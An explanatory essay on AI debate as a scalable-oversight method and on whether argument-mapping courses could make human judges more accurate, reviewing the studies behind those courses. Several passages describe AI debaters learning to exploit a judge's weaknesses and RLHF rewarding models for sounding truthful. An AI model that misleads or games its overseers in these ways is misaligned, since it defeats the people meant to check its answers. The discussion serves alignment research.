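# Can argument mapping training make people better judges of AI debate?

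## What is AI debate, and why might its judges need training?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a judge picks the answer that seems true. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge is usually a person, and the method fails if a clever debater can talk them into the wrong answer.

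Argument mapping is a method for teaching critical thinking in which students draw the claims, reasons and objections in a text as a tree. A debate transcript also contains claims, reasons and objections, so people who have learned to map arguments might judge debates more accurately. This is only a guess so far, and testing it requires first understanding what a debate judge has to do.

### The supervision problem

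Developers train AI models partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted scores. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies this problem. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

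Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. Some researchers, including Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, prefer the term "amplified oversight". Debate is one such method. A person who could never find the flaw in an expert's argument may still recognise it once a rival expert points it out, and in a debate the rival has an incentive to do so.

### How a debate runs

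*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates debate with an example in which you ask two systems where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The first has no reply, so you choose Bali.

The two systems could have argued about heat, jet lag or cost instead. But a system that is good at debate can predict which arguments would lose, and it will pick its best one. The exchange you read is therefore some evidence of how the others would have gone.

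Experiments need stricter rules. Michael and colleagues used people in place of AI systems for their main debates, most of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and had them argue over reading comprehension questions. A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and states a prior belief as a probability for each. Each debater has one of the answers to defend, assigned at random.
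2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn, in up to 750 characters each. The judge sees neither reply until both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer and the delay would give the lie away.
4. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and decides whether to continue.
5. When the judge stops, the latest probabilities are the verdict.

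The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue. Before that deduction, a judge who ends with 80% on the right answer scores −0.32, one who ends at 50% scores −1, and one who makes a confident mistake and ends at 1% scores −6.6. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they really believe, so the score rewards calibration (a match between stated confidence and how often the judge is right) as well as picking the right side.

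A debater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer. If the debaters were AI systems, this score would be the training signal. Developers would run many debates and reward each system according to the judge's verdict, which would push it towards whatever kind of argument wins.

That reward does not measure whether an answer is true. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best play in this game yields true and useful answers. Michael and colleagues state that this requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie, which depends partly on the judge. If judges repeatedly fall for the same sort of bad argument, training the debaters will produce more arguments of that sort.

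### What the debaters know and the judge does not

Researchers would like to use debate on questions that nobody can answer independently, but they can't measure judge accuracy on such questions. So they pick questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction short stories, averaging about 27,700 characters long, that only the debaters could read. This arrangement, called information asymmetry, stands in for the gap between a future AI system and its human supervisor.

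Each debater may quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlights genuine quotations, so one round can reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Everything else a debater writes may be false. Irving and Askell explain why the judge needs some checkable facts with the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen. Debating the result would be useless because the judge couldn't check either claim. The judges also had little idea of the right answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the judge's prior belief lay between 45% and 55%.

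This setup copies only part of the real problem. The debaters had read more than the judges, but they were not better reasoners, since the same 19 people took both roles. A very capable AI system could both know more and argue better than its judge, and the skills that were enough to judge these debates might not be enough then.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether judges do better with two opposing experts than with one, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, right or wrong. In the version that Michael and colleagues used, the consultant had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. The consultant's length limits were twice those of each debater, so that the judge saw as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate.

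"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" uses consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person relies on one expert who may be unreliable, but a consultant with the wrong answer deliberately tries to mislead, whereas an ordinary model may only drift towards telling people what they want to hear. An ordinary model may also be right far more than half the time. Judges in the experiment were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, which is evidence that an honest opponent helps against an expert who is trying to mislead. The experiment didn't measure how debate compares with RLHF in ordinary use.

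Consultancy is also useful in a study of judge training. If a course in argument mapping raised judges' accuracy as much in consultancy as in debate, it would seem to have taught them to examine any argument more closely, but nothing specific about weighing two sides against each other.

### Strong judges, weak judges and a possible threshold

Debate could improve or worsen a judge's verdicts. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier. Judges gain reasoning power from the debaters if they can follow arguments they could never have come up with and will give up a bias once somebody exposes it. But if judges welcome any statement that supports what they already think, debaters have a reason to supply such statements, and the winner may be the debater who has best learned the judge's weaknesses.

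From this they derive a threshold model, in which debate works with judges above some level of ability and fails with judges below it. They call this only an intuition, and say it could be wrong if the region between success and failure is very wide, or if the threshold varies so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also don't know which side of the threshold ordinary people would be on.

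The benefit of training judges depends heavily on how their reliability changes with ability. If there is a sharp threshold, a modest improvement could help people just below it a great deal but people far below it almost not at all. If reliability instead rises gradually over a wide range of ability, each small improvement would make judges slightly more reliable. An experiment that measures only average accuracy on questions of a single difficulty could not distinguish these cases.

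Their own informal trials include one clear failure of judging. Two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued over whether two classes of computational problem, P and BPP, are probably equal, and the layperson who sat through the whole debate picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out and so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. Two anecdotes can't show that the questions made the difference. Still, a change of format might fix a mistake like the first judge's more easily than a course in reasoning would.

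### "Superjudges" and the question of training

The optimistic case rests on an analogy with forecasting. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and better than many professionals for years. Their skill came from particular methods and habits of thought, and it improved with practice. Even brief training helped forecasters in general. Irving and Askell think a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges", people whose judging would make us confident that debate leads to good behaviour.

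The analogy is weaker in two ways. Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but judges of the most important questions may never learn whether they were right. Irving and Askell propose beginning with questions that have known answers. AI debaters would also adapt to the judge, whereas world events don't adapt to the forecaster. Irving and Askell note that, once the judge is fixed, the debaters to worry about are the ones who learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. A habit that protects a judge from ordinary bad arguments might protect much less against arguments that a system has selected for getting past that habit.

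They ask social scientists, among other questions, "Can we train people to be better judges?" They suggest peer review, practice, debiasing, formal training such as argument mapping, expert panels and tournaments, but don't predict which would work best. For argument mapping, they cite one study, from 2012, of its effect on critical thinking in online courses.

Another question on their list, whether the ability to judge carries over from one domain to another, may matter more. They distinguish this ability from knowledge, because expertise often fails to generalise but skill in evaluating arguments might carry over. If it doesn't, people would need new training for every subject, and there would be little reason to trust their judgments on subjects where nobody can check the result.

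The cost of training judges also matters. Irving and Askell cannot rule out that aligning an advanced system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A semester-long course would be hard to provide to that many people, even if it produced excellent judges.

Studies of reasoning courses often report their results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. For example, if trained students average 70 points on a test, untrained students average 65, and the standard deviation within each group is 10, then d is 0.5. To interpret d, a reader needs to know which standard deviation the researchers used.

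### Where the question stands now

AISI took up much of this programme. Its agenda starts from systematic human error, meaning mistakes that people repeatedly make in the same direction, and AISI credits Irving and Askell's paper with inspiring eight research problems. AISI asks whether it helps to give more weight to confident raters, pool many people's ratings, let raters talk before they decide, give them more time for reflection, or let them query the model. The remaining problems concern surface signs of trustworthiness, help from weaker AI systems, and debate itself. The list doesn't include formal training for judges. The closest question is whether people can learn how much time to spend on a choice.

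AISI may still think training is useful, since it presents the eight problems as examples. But leaving it out fits the agenda's framing of the task as mechanism design, which takes the raters' limitations as given and arranges the process so that good outputs still win. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, invited researchers to apply for funding to work on the same problems.

Procedures such as pooling judges' verdicts can only help so much, which makes training worth considering. If 11 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. And if the same misleading argument fools all of them, 11 verdicts are little more reliable than one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related worry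 that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Training could in principle reduce the judges' shared errors before pooling, but it could also give every judge the same new blind spot.

AISI researchers have since widened the case for studying human supervisors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

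- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and disagree about them
- attention runs short, and so does throughput, the amount of output that people can review
- people struggle to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently
- verification often takes more expertise than the supervisor has

Argument mapping is most clearly relevant to biased judgement. It may also be relevant to verification, if a map helps a layperson see which claim most needs checking. It can't settle a conflict of values, and it might well reduce throughput, since a judge who stops to draw a map gets through fewer debates.

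Irving has left AISI and in 2026 co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit focused on theory and automating alignment research. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Irving said that the plans at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of scalable oversight, but that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays after a few turns. People can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. An argument map would seem most useful to a judge in debates that long, which AI systems cannot yet sustain.

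## What does argument mapping training teach?

Argument mapping courses teach people to read ordinary prose and work out what its author wants to establish, what evidence the author gives, and which parts of that evidence depend on each other. Many educated people find this hard. Davies (2012) describes an experiment with 76 university students in which only 30% could pick out the claims and the reasons in a text and tell them apart. Students also mistook counterclaims for the author's main claim, an error that would lead a debate judge to credit a debater with the opponent's case.

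### The parts of a map

A claim in a map is a complete sentence that makes one point and could be true or false. Questions and commands don't qualify, and neither does a sentence with "because" in the middle, since it contains an argument. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, give the example of someone who says that the poor have more power than the rich in a democracy because there are more of them. The mapper puts the two halves in separate boxes joined by a line. The conclusion goes at the top of the map, with the evidence for it underneath.

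A reason usually consists of several claims that support the conclusion only together. Twardy's *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* gives the example "Socrates is mortal because Socrates is human." This argument also needs the unstated claim that all humans are mortal, which the mapper adds in square brackets to mark it as an addition. The two claims are co-premises, so they sit under a single line. Separate lines would mean that either claim could support the conclusion without the other, which is false.

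In an argument map, separate reasons get separate lines. If someone wants to go to Rome because it is beautiful and because their relatives live there, a listener who thinks Rome is ugly can still accept the point about the relatives.

An objection is built like a reason but counts against a claim, and a rebuttal is an objection to an objection. Each attaches to the specific claim it attacks. Mapping programs use colours or labels to distinguish these parts. Rationale, for example, shows reasons in green, objections in red and rebuttals in orange.

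### How to draw one

Davies and colleagues give students eight steps, some of which concern layout, such as putting more general claims higher up. For a judge the main work is as follows:

1. Find the main conclusion. It may come last, or the author may never state it. Davies and colleagues suggest asking "What's the point?"
2. Find everything that the author offers in support of it, and drop repetition and filler.
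3. Separate independent reasons from co-premises. Imagine that one claim is false and ask whether the others still support the conclusion. If they don't, the claims belong together.
4. Supply the missing premises and mark them as additions.
5. Attach each objection to the claim it attacks and each rebuttal to the objection it answers.
6. Only then judge the argument. Start at the bottom, ask whether each claim is true and how strongly it supports the one above, and work upwards.

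Supplying missing premises takes the most skill. Neil Thomason, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, devised two checks for it. The Rabbit Rule requires every important term in the conclusion to appear in each reason for it, because you can't pull a rabbit out of a hat that doesn't contain one. The Holding Hands rule requires every important term in a premise to appear again in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

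Twardy applies them to an editorial arguing that Australia should open safe injecting rooms for heroin users because the rooms would reduce deaths. The conclusion contains the word "should" but the stated reason doesn't, so the Rabbit Rule requires a premise about what Australia should do. A plausible one is that Australia should reduce heroin deaths if it can do so without other significant social costs. "Other significant social costs" now appears in only one place, so Holding Hands requires a further premise, that injecting rooms would not bring such costs. An opponent of the policy would probably want to attack that premise, which the editorial never mentioned.

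The checks only compare words, so a bad argument can pass both. An example is "Nothing beats a good steak, and a crust of bread beats nothing, so a crust of bread beats a good steak." All the terms match, but "nothing" has a different meaning in each premise.

Rider and Thomason (2008), in *Cognitive and Pedagogical Benefits of Argument Mapping*, advise leaving most trivial premises out of a map, because including them all makes it too big to be useful. They admit that nobody has a precise rule for where to stop adding premises. What counts as trivial depends on the audience, and a dishonest debater would want the judge to treat a false premise as trivial.

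The last step, judging, also needs stopping points. Twardy's students could end a line of argument on a stated ground such as expert opinion, eyewitness testimony or common knowledge. In a debate, verified quotations would be natural stopping points. Co-premises support a conclusion only together, so if one fails, the whole reason gives no support, but separate reasons are unaffected. Twardy adds that in practice people alternate between drawing the map and judging the argument, since they often notice a gap only when they try to judge.

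### A debate turned into a map

Suppose that two AI systems debate whether the stone bridge in the invented town of Harnley opened before 1850. Debater A argues that it did and Debater B argues that it opened later. Only the debaters can read the town's records. The debate has eight turns:

1. Debater A cites a traveller's letter, dated June 1849, that describes crossing "the bridge at Harnley" by coach.
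2. Debater B answers that the town council made its last payment to the bridge's builders in 1853.
3. Debater A replies that this council was slow to pay. It made its last payment for the town school four years after the school opened.
4. Debater B replies that an outside auditor checked the council's accounts and found no mistakes.
5. Debater A adds that the council's toll book for the river crossing begins in 1848.
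6. Debater B points out that a ferry used the same crossing and also charged tolls.
7. Debater A says that the traveller was a land surveyor who dated letters with care.
8. Debater B says that the accounts settle the matter and the answer is obvious.

A judge who reads this quickly might lean towards Debater B, who has official accounts and an auditor, while Debater A's main evidence is one private letter. Here is the map, with unstated premises in square brackets:

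- The stone bridge at Harnley opened before 1850.
  - Reason (Debater A)
    - A letter dated June 1849 describes crossing a bridge at Harnley. (turn 1)
      - Reason (Debater A): The writer was a surveyor who dated letters with care. (turn 7)
    - [The bridge in the letter was the stone bridge.]
  - Reason (Debater A)
    - The toll book for the crossing begins in 1848. (turn 5)
    - [The first tolls in the book were for the stone bridge.]
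      - Objection (Debater B): A ferry used the same crossing and also charged tolls. (turn 6)
  - Objection (Debater B)
    - The council made its last payment to the builders in 1853. (turn 2)
      - Reason (Debater B): An auditor found no mistakes in the accounts. (turn 4)
    - [The bridge cannot have opened years before the last payment.]
      - Rebuttal (Debater A): The last payment for the school came four years after it opened. (turn 3)

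Turn 8 isn't on the map because it gives no new reason.

Debater A went back to the letter, and nobody answered the objection about the ferry. The toll book can't count for much until somebody shows that its earliest entries were for the bridge.

Debater B's point about the auditor addresses the wrong claim, though it sounds like an answer to the charge of late payment. Debater A never disputed that the last payment came in 1853. The debaters disagreed about whether the bridge could have opened years earlier, and accurate accounts can record a late payment. Debater A's rebuttal therefore still stands.

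That leaves the letter, which is relevant only if the bridge it mentions was the stone bridge. Neither debater stated this premise, but a judge can find it with the Rabbit Rule, because the conclusion specifies a stone bridge and the letter doesn't. If Harnley had an older wooden bridge in 1849, Debater A's best evidence shows nothing about the stone one.

The map can't show whether there was an older bridge or how strong the unanswered points are, and one late payment for a school is fairly weak evidence of how the council paid for a bridge. But a judge who can question the debaters now knows to ask about an older bridge and to look for a quotation in the answer.

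An argument map leaves out some of the evidence in a debate. Davies and colleagues warn students against counting mistakes. Students tend to think that the side with the most outrageous errors must be wrong, but a bad reason for a claim doesn't make the claim less likely. This is good advice for reading a newspaper, but skilled AI debaters choose their best arguments, so if Debater B doesn't mention an older bridge, that is some evidence that there wasn't one. A judge who relied on the map alone would miss this evidence, because the map only shows arguments that the debaters made.

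### Where the method came from

People have diagrammed arguments for about two centuries. The earliest argument map is usually said to be in Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* (1826), though *Earliest argument map* (van Gelder, 2009) notes that Whately drew a template, not a map of a real argument. In 1913 the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting legal evidence. *Wigmore's Chart* (Goodwin, 2000) describes it as a tree diagram to help advocates analyse the proof of facts at trial, which makes it the closest precedent for a map for debate judges. According to Davies and colleagues, Monroe Beardsley set the standard format for logic teaching in 1950, and in 1958 Stephen Toulmin added the "warrant" that justifies a step from evidence to claim. Stephen Thomas introduced linked premises in 1973 and proposed that maps include objections. *Argument diagramming in logic,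 law and artificial intelligence* (Reed, Walton and Macagno) surveys this work and its later uses in computing. Mapping remained a minor classroom technique until software let people easily rearrange a map without redrawing it.

### How the courses run

The steps are simple but take a long time to carry out. Twardy, who has a background in analytic philosophy, took over an hour to map a familiar argument by David Hume, and estimates that a newcomer needs 30 minutes or more for any two-paragraph argument. Courses therefore consist mostly of practice.

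The best-known argument mapping training is the Reason! method, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder and others developed at the University of Melbourne around 2000. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, base it on the psychologist Anders Ericsson's research into how musicians, athletes and chess players become experts. Ericsson found that after a certain point, experience alone doesn't make people better. A social tennis player, for example, can play for years without improving. Experts improve through what he called deliberate practice. They work in short, concentrated sessions on exercises that target a particular skill, and a coach corrects them. They repeat each exercise until they have mastered it, then move on to harder ones.

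A university can't give every student a coach, so the Melbourne team wrote a program called Reason!Able to do part of a coach's work. In *How to Improve Critical Thinking Using Educational Technology*, van Gelder explains that students could build only properly structured maps in it, and that a cartoon Socrates gave prompts, such as asking whether the student could dispute an objection. A separate mode let students rate each reason as strong or weak. The program couldn't check whether a map was right. Students compared their work with model maps, and tutors could find a student's mistakes more quickly in a map than in an essay.

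The course lasted 12 weeks, with two lectures and a tutorial each week and four modules of increasing difficulty. One of the simplest exercises used a two-sentence internet comment about whether the United States had declared war on Al Qaeda. Rider and Thomason report that students were assessed on 20 to 30 arguments a semester, most of them a paragraph long and taken from the press. For each, they drew a map, rated the claims and the links, and wrote half a page of criticism.

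In other philosophy classes that used mapping, Rider and Thomason saw students become much better at aiming a criticism at a specific part of an argument, and at telling an objection to the conclusion from an objection to one of the reasons. They stress that this evidence is anecdotal. A judge needs the same skills to notice that Debater B's auditor answers the wrong claim.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a more intensive course, a seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. Each class had 15 students and three instructors. In a typical week, students spent three hours in class, where groups of two or three worked on three or four passages from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". They then spent an average of five and a half hours on a problem set. They could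 bring drafts to a weekly help session and revise them before handing them in, and each student then received detailed written comments. The instructors withheld grades during the semester because they thought grades would distract students from the comments.

For the first four weeks, students filled in blanks in ready-made maps in their problem sets, with less help as time went on. They then drew maps from scratch in MindMup, a free program. Students rated the difficulty of each problem set out of 5, and the instructors adjusted the next one to keep the rating near 4.

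The two courses involved very different amounts of work. The Princeton instructors planned for at least 10 hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours over 12 weeks. At Melbourne, the software logged an average of only 10 hours per student over the whole semester, not counting classes. Melbourne students who estimated their own effort said they spent 4.7 hours a week on the subject, but these estimates were only weakly related to the logged hours. Studies that describe their training as "a semester of argument mapping" may therefore involve very different amounts of practice.

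*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) lists three common types of argument mapping exercise: mapping the argument in a short text, mapping an argument of one's own, and turning a finished map into prose. Judging a debate is most like mapping a text, but a debate has two authors, and one of them is trying to mislead the reader.

A later version of the Melbourne course used mastery learning, in which students must pass each module before they start the next. *Teaching Critical Thinking with Rationale* (ter Berg and van der Brugge, 2013) describes online quizzes that students could retake without penalty, with instant explanations of right and wrong answers. In lectures, students explained their maps to each other in small groups. The instructors taught this version to working intelligence analysts as well as undergraduates. Analysts are more like debate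 judges than undergraduates are, because they also have to weigh conflicting evidence on questions of fact.

The amount of feedback tutors can give limits how far any of these courses can grow. When Twardy taught at Melbourne, each homework set had about six problems, and the tutors had time to mark only two. In a 2015 chapter, van Gelder named the shortage of skilled instructors as a key obstacle to wider use. In 2001 he had thought that computer science was far from producing a program that could judge students' reasoning. Language models could probably do much of that marking now, which would make it cheaper to train thousands of judges. But the judges would then learn what a good argument looks like from systems much like the ones they are supposed to supervise.

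### What students get wrong

The most common error Twardy saw was drawing co-premises as separate reasons. People rarely need the distinction in everyday reasoning, and even very bright students got it wrong surprisingly often. They improved, but never stopped making the mistake entirely. It would be a serious mistake for a judge. If a debater's case needed two claims to be true, the judge would see two independent arguments, and would think one still supported the case after the opponent had refuted the other.

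Students also knew the Rabbit Rule by heart but broke it in most of their own maps for the first half of the semester, usually by leaving out the premise their argument depended on most. They easily spotted the same fault in other people's maps. Twardy thinks their minds supplied the missing premise without their noticing. A judge could fill a gap in a debater's argument in the same way.

When students did supply a premise, they often made it too strong. Some third-year students mapping an argument about cognitive bias wrote "People see what they expect", which describes delusion. The author more likely meant that people interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. Rider and Thomason tell students to ask whether the author would consider the map fair.

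Another group confused evidence with explanation. They had read about a researcher who travelled the southern United States in 1930 with two Chinese friends and received good service at all but one of about 250 hotels and restaurants. Six months later the researcher wrote to ask whether they would serve Chinese customers, and almost all of the 130 that replied said no. The textbook used this result as evidence for a theory that people act inconsistently with their stated beliefs. Most of the students instead mapped the theory as a reason to believe the result. After Twardy pointed out the difference, most of them corrected the mistake within another map or two.

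Some students treated mapping as a game of boxes and arrows, and objected that "maybe this could happen" without saying how, or how likely it was. Twardy saw much less of this by the end of the semester. An AI debater could raise any number of such objections, and a judge who only checked whether each one had a reply would give them far too much weight.

### Is practice the essential ingredient?

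Students on the Melbourne course improved on reasoning tests. Van Gelder argues that practice mattered most, and that mapping software came second because it made the practice better. Teachers elsewhere got weaker results with the method, which van Gelder attributes to their keeping the maps but cutting the practice. If he is right, giving debate judges a one-hour tutorial in mapping would barely test the method.

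van Gelder (2010), in *How are critical thinking skills acquired*, defends this view against four rivals. Some people think that chess or formal logic strengthens the mind in general, but skill at chess doesn't carry over to evaluating political debates. Others rely on lectures about the theory of reasoning, or expect students to pick up the skill while they study ordinary subjects, and van Gelder thinks that the weak reasoning of many graduates counts against this last approach. A fourth view holds that evolution gave people only specialised ways of thinking, with no general skill to train. Van Gelder's main reply is that practice seems to work.

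The Melbourne data support the practice view only weakly. The correlation between hours logged in the software and improvement was 0.31, so logged practice accounted for about 10% of the variation in improvement. The team's six measures of practice together accounted for 20%. Van Gelder and colleagues had expected a stronger relationship. They point out that the measurements were imprecise and that students chose how much to practise, which could have hidden part of the effect. Letting students choose could also have exaggerated the effect, if keener students both practised more and learned more from everything else in the course.

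The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute, because any disappointing result could be blamed on students not practising enough. A fair test would have to fix the hours of practice in advance.

Twardy emphasizes the maps. Traditional critical thinking classes, especially those based on formal logic, may involve nearly as much practice as the Melbourne course, and Twardy suspects they would not produce the same improvement even with equal hours of practice.

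## How much does the training improve reasoning, and is the diagram responsible?

Students usually score higher on reasoning tests after an argument mapping course than before it. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because university itself improves reasoning a little and people tend to do better on a test the second time. Comparisons with other students suggest that a semester of mapping adds about a third to a half of a standard deviation. With a benefit of that size, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained student about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had no benefit.

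It is less clear that drawing diagrams causes the improvement. The courses also gave students many hours of practice and a lot of feedback, and the larger studies can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the maps.

### The Melbourne and Monash courses

Van Gelder's team at the University of Melbourne tested its students at the start and end of each semester. *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002* (Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues, 2002) reports the results alongside those of three courses that did not use the mapping software, two of them at Monash University. All the students in the table took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST), which has 34 multiple-choice questions. The last column shows the average gain divided by 4.46, the standard deviation of scores in the test's manual.

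| Course | Year | Students | Average gain (questions) | Gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, mapping, taught by van Gelder | 2000 | 50 | 3.96 | 0.89 |
| Melbourne, mapping, taught by van Gelder | 2001 | 114 | 3.98 | 0.89 |
| Melbourne, mapping, taught by Twardy | 2002 | 117 | 3.25 | 0.73 |
| Monash, philosophy | 2001 | 61 | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| Monash, six weeks of philosophy and six of traditional critical thinking | 2001 | 174 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
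| Melbourne, history and philosophy of science | 2001 | 42 | 1.50 | 0.34 |

van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains in critical thinking skills?*, puts the method's effect at about 0.8 standard deviations. That figure counts everything that happened to the students between the two tests. Across all the students in the table, those who learned mapping gained an average of 3.7 questions and the others gained 1.3. The difference is 2.4 questions, or about 0.53 standard deviations.

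Even 0.53 may be too high. Nobody assigned students to these courses at random, and the courses differed in lecturer, subject and workload. The Melbourne mapping students also had a reason to try hard, because the better of their two scores counted for 5% of their grade. Donohue and colleagues mention this incentive only for the mapping courses. If the other students had no such incentive, some of the difference could be due to effort.

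Van Gelder's talent as a teacher probably doesn't explain the gains. In 1999 he taught the same subject twice, using traditional methods in the first semester and a prototype of the mapping software in the second. On a different multiple-choice test, the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, the traditional class gained 0.02 standard deviations and the mapping class gained 0.39.

Twardy suspected that the inventor's enthusiasm caused much of the improvement, and took over the course in 2002 partly to find out. Twardy was new to the curriculum, had little teaching experience and thought the first half of the semester went badly, but the class still gained 0.73 standard deviations.

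The Melbourne team also set a 30-minute written test. Outside experts marked the answers without knowing whether students wrote them before or after the course. In 2000, the gain was 0.54 standard deviations by one expert's marks and 1.13 by another's, although both marked the same 62 students. In 2001, the gains were 0.85 and 0.55. So the students got better at writing about arguments, but it is hard to say by how much, and Donohue and colleagues have no written tests from the other courses for comparison.

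A little evidence suggests that the gains last. More than nine months after the 2001 course, 20 of its students took the CCTST again. They averaged 19.3 before the course, 23.7 at the end, and 23.7 on the later test. But they were taking the test for the third time, and they had volunteered, so students who had forgotten most of the course might have been less willing to come back.

### Analysing arguments at Carnegie Mellon

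Multiple-choice questions test the skill of analysing an argument only indirectly. In *Visualizing Arguments Improves Critical Thinking Skills*, Harrell tested it directly with 269 students who took introductory philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University in 2004. At the start and end of the semester, the students read short arguments. For each one, they stated the conclusion and premises, chose how the premises worked together, and explained whether the argument was good. Some instructors taught argument diagramming, to 103 students in total. The others taught more traditional methods, such as listing an argument's statements and picking out the conclusion.

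Students improved a lot whether or not they drew correct diagrams. Those who drew none on the final test raised their scores by 18 percentage points in both semesters, while those who drew at least three raised theirs by 22 points in spring and 23 in fall. A student who starts at 80% can't gain 30 points, so Harrell also calculated each student's gain as a share of the largest gain possible. By this measure, students with at least three correct diagrams achieved 56% of the possible gain in spring and 50% in fall, compared with 39% and 30% for students with none.

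Harrell considers this strong confirmation that learning to draw diagrams improves critical thinking. But students who understand an argument will tend to both diagram it and answer the other questions correctly, so the same pattern could appear even if diagrams taught nobody anything. Students who drew one or two correct diagrams did no better than students who drew none. Harrell suggests this may be because most of the students with one or two had never learned the method and got a diagram right by accident.

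Comparing whole classes avoids this problem, and the classes that taught diagramming gained significantly more. But students chose their own classes, and each class had a different instructor. The markers did not see names, but the test also asked students to draw the structure of each argument, so the drawings would often have shown who had learned diagramming.

The test also closely resembled what the diagramming classes had practised. This is less of a drawback for debate judging, because judges also have to find conclusions and premises. But they have to find them in pages of text written to persuade, rather than in a few sentences written to be analysed, as the students did.

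Almost all of this evidence comes from undergraduates at selective universities. Davies and colleagues state that before-and-after tests have also shown a benefit for intelligence analysts, but they give no separate figure for the analysts.

### The Princeton seminar

The best study is of the Princeton seminar, in which first-year students mapped passages of professional philosophy for 12 weeks. Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues gave LSAT Logical Reasoning questions to 105 seminar students and 56 control students at the start and end of the semester. Half the students took one version of the test first and half took the other, so that a difference in difficulty could not be mistaken for improvement.

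The study was not randomised, because Princeton admits students to its seminars by application. Cullen and colleagues mostly looked for controls among students who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place. This was sensible, because students who want to spend a semester analysing arguments probably differ from those who don't, and an uninterested control group would have made the seminar look more effective than it was.

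Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and control students answered 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.71, which is in different units from the Melbourne results, although the numbers look similar.

The 0.71 is the difference between the groups' gains, 2.12 questions, divided by the standard deviation of the gains, which was about 3. Donohue and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the scores instead. Scores usually vary more than gains because strong students outscore weak ones on both tests, and subtracting the first score from the second removes this lasting difference. At Princeton the standard deviation of the scores was 4.1, so dividing 2.12 by it gives 0.52.

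The seminar group also started lower, averaging 15.9 questions on the first test against the control group's 17.4. People who start low tend to gain more even without teaching, partly because some of them had a bad day the first time. In the Princeton data, students gained about 0.4 fewer questions for each extra question they got right on the first test. Starting 1.5 questions lower would therefore add about 0.6 questions to the seminar group's gain by itself. Subtracting this from 2.12 leaves about 1.5, which is the estimate that Cullen and colleagues obtain when they adjust for starting scores.

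| Difference between the groups | Divided by | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.12 questions, unadjusted | about 3, the standard deviation of gains | 0.71 |
| 2.12 questions, unadjusted | 4.1, the standard deviation of scores | 0.52 |
| 1.5 questions, adjusted for starting scores | 4.1, the standard deviation of scores | 0.37 |

The adjusted figure is the best estimate of the seminar's effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 2.34 questions, or about 0.16 to 0.57 standard deviations, so the true benefit could be quite small or fairly large. At the end of the semester, the seminar students averaged about 18.5 correct answers and the control students about 17.9.

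Cullen and colleagues compare the seminar students' improvement to the gap between the median students at a top-10 and a top-30 American law school. That comparison uses the full 2.6-question gain, but the seminar itself seems to have caused a little over half of it.

Boggess and Bendit-Shtull, in *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study*, reanalysed the data to check whether differences between the groups could explain the result. They found that the seminar students had significantly lower scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam (p = 0.02), although Cullen and colleagues had described the two groups as similar in ability. The seminar group also appeared to contain more women and fewer science majors.

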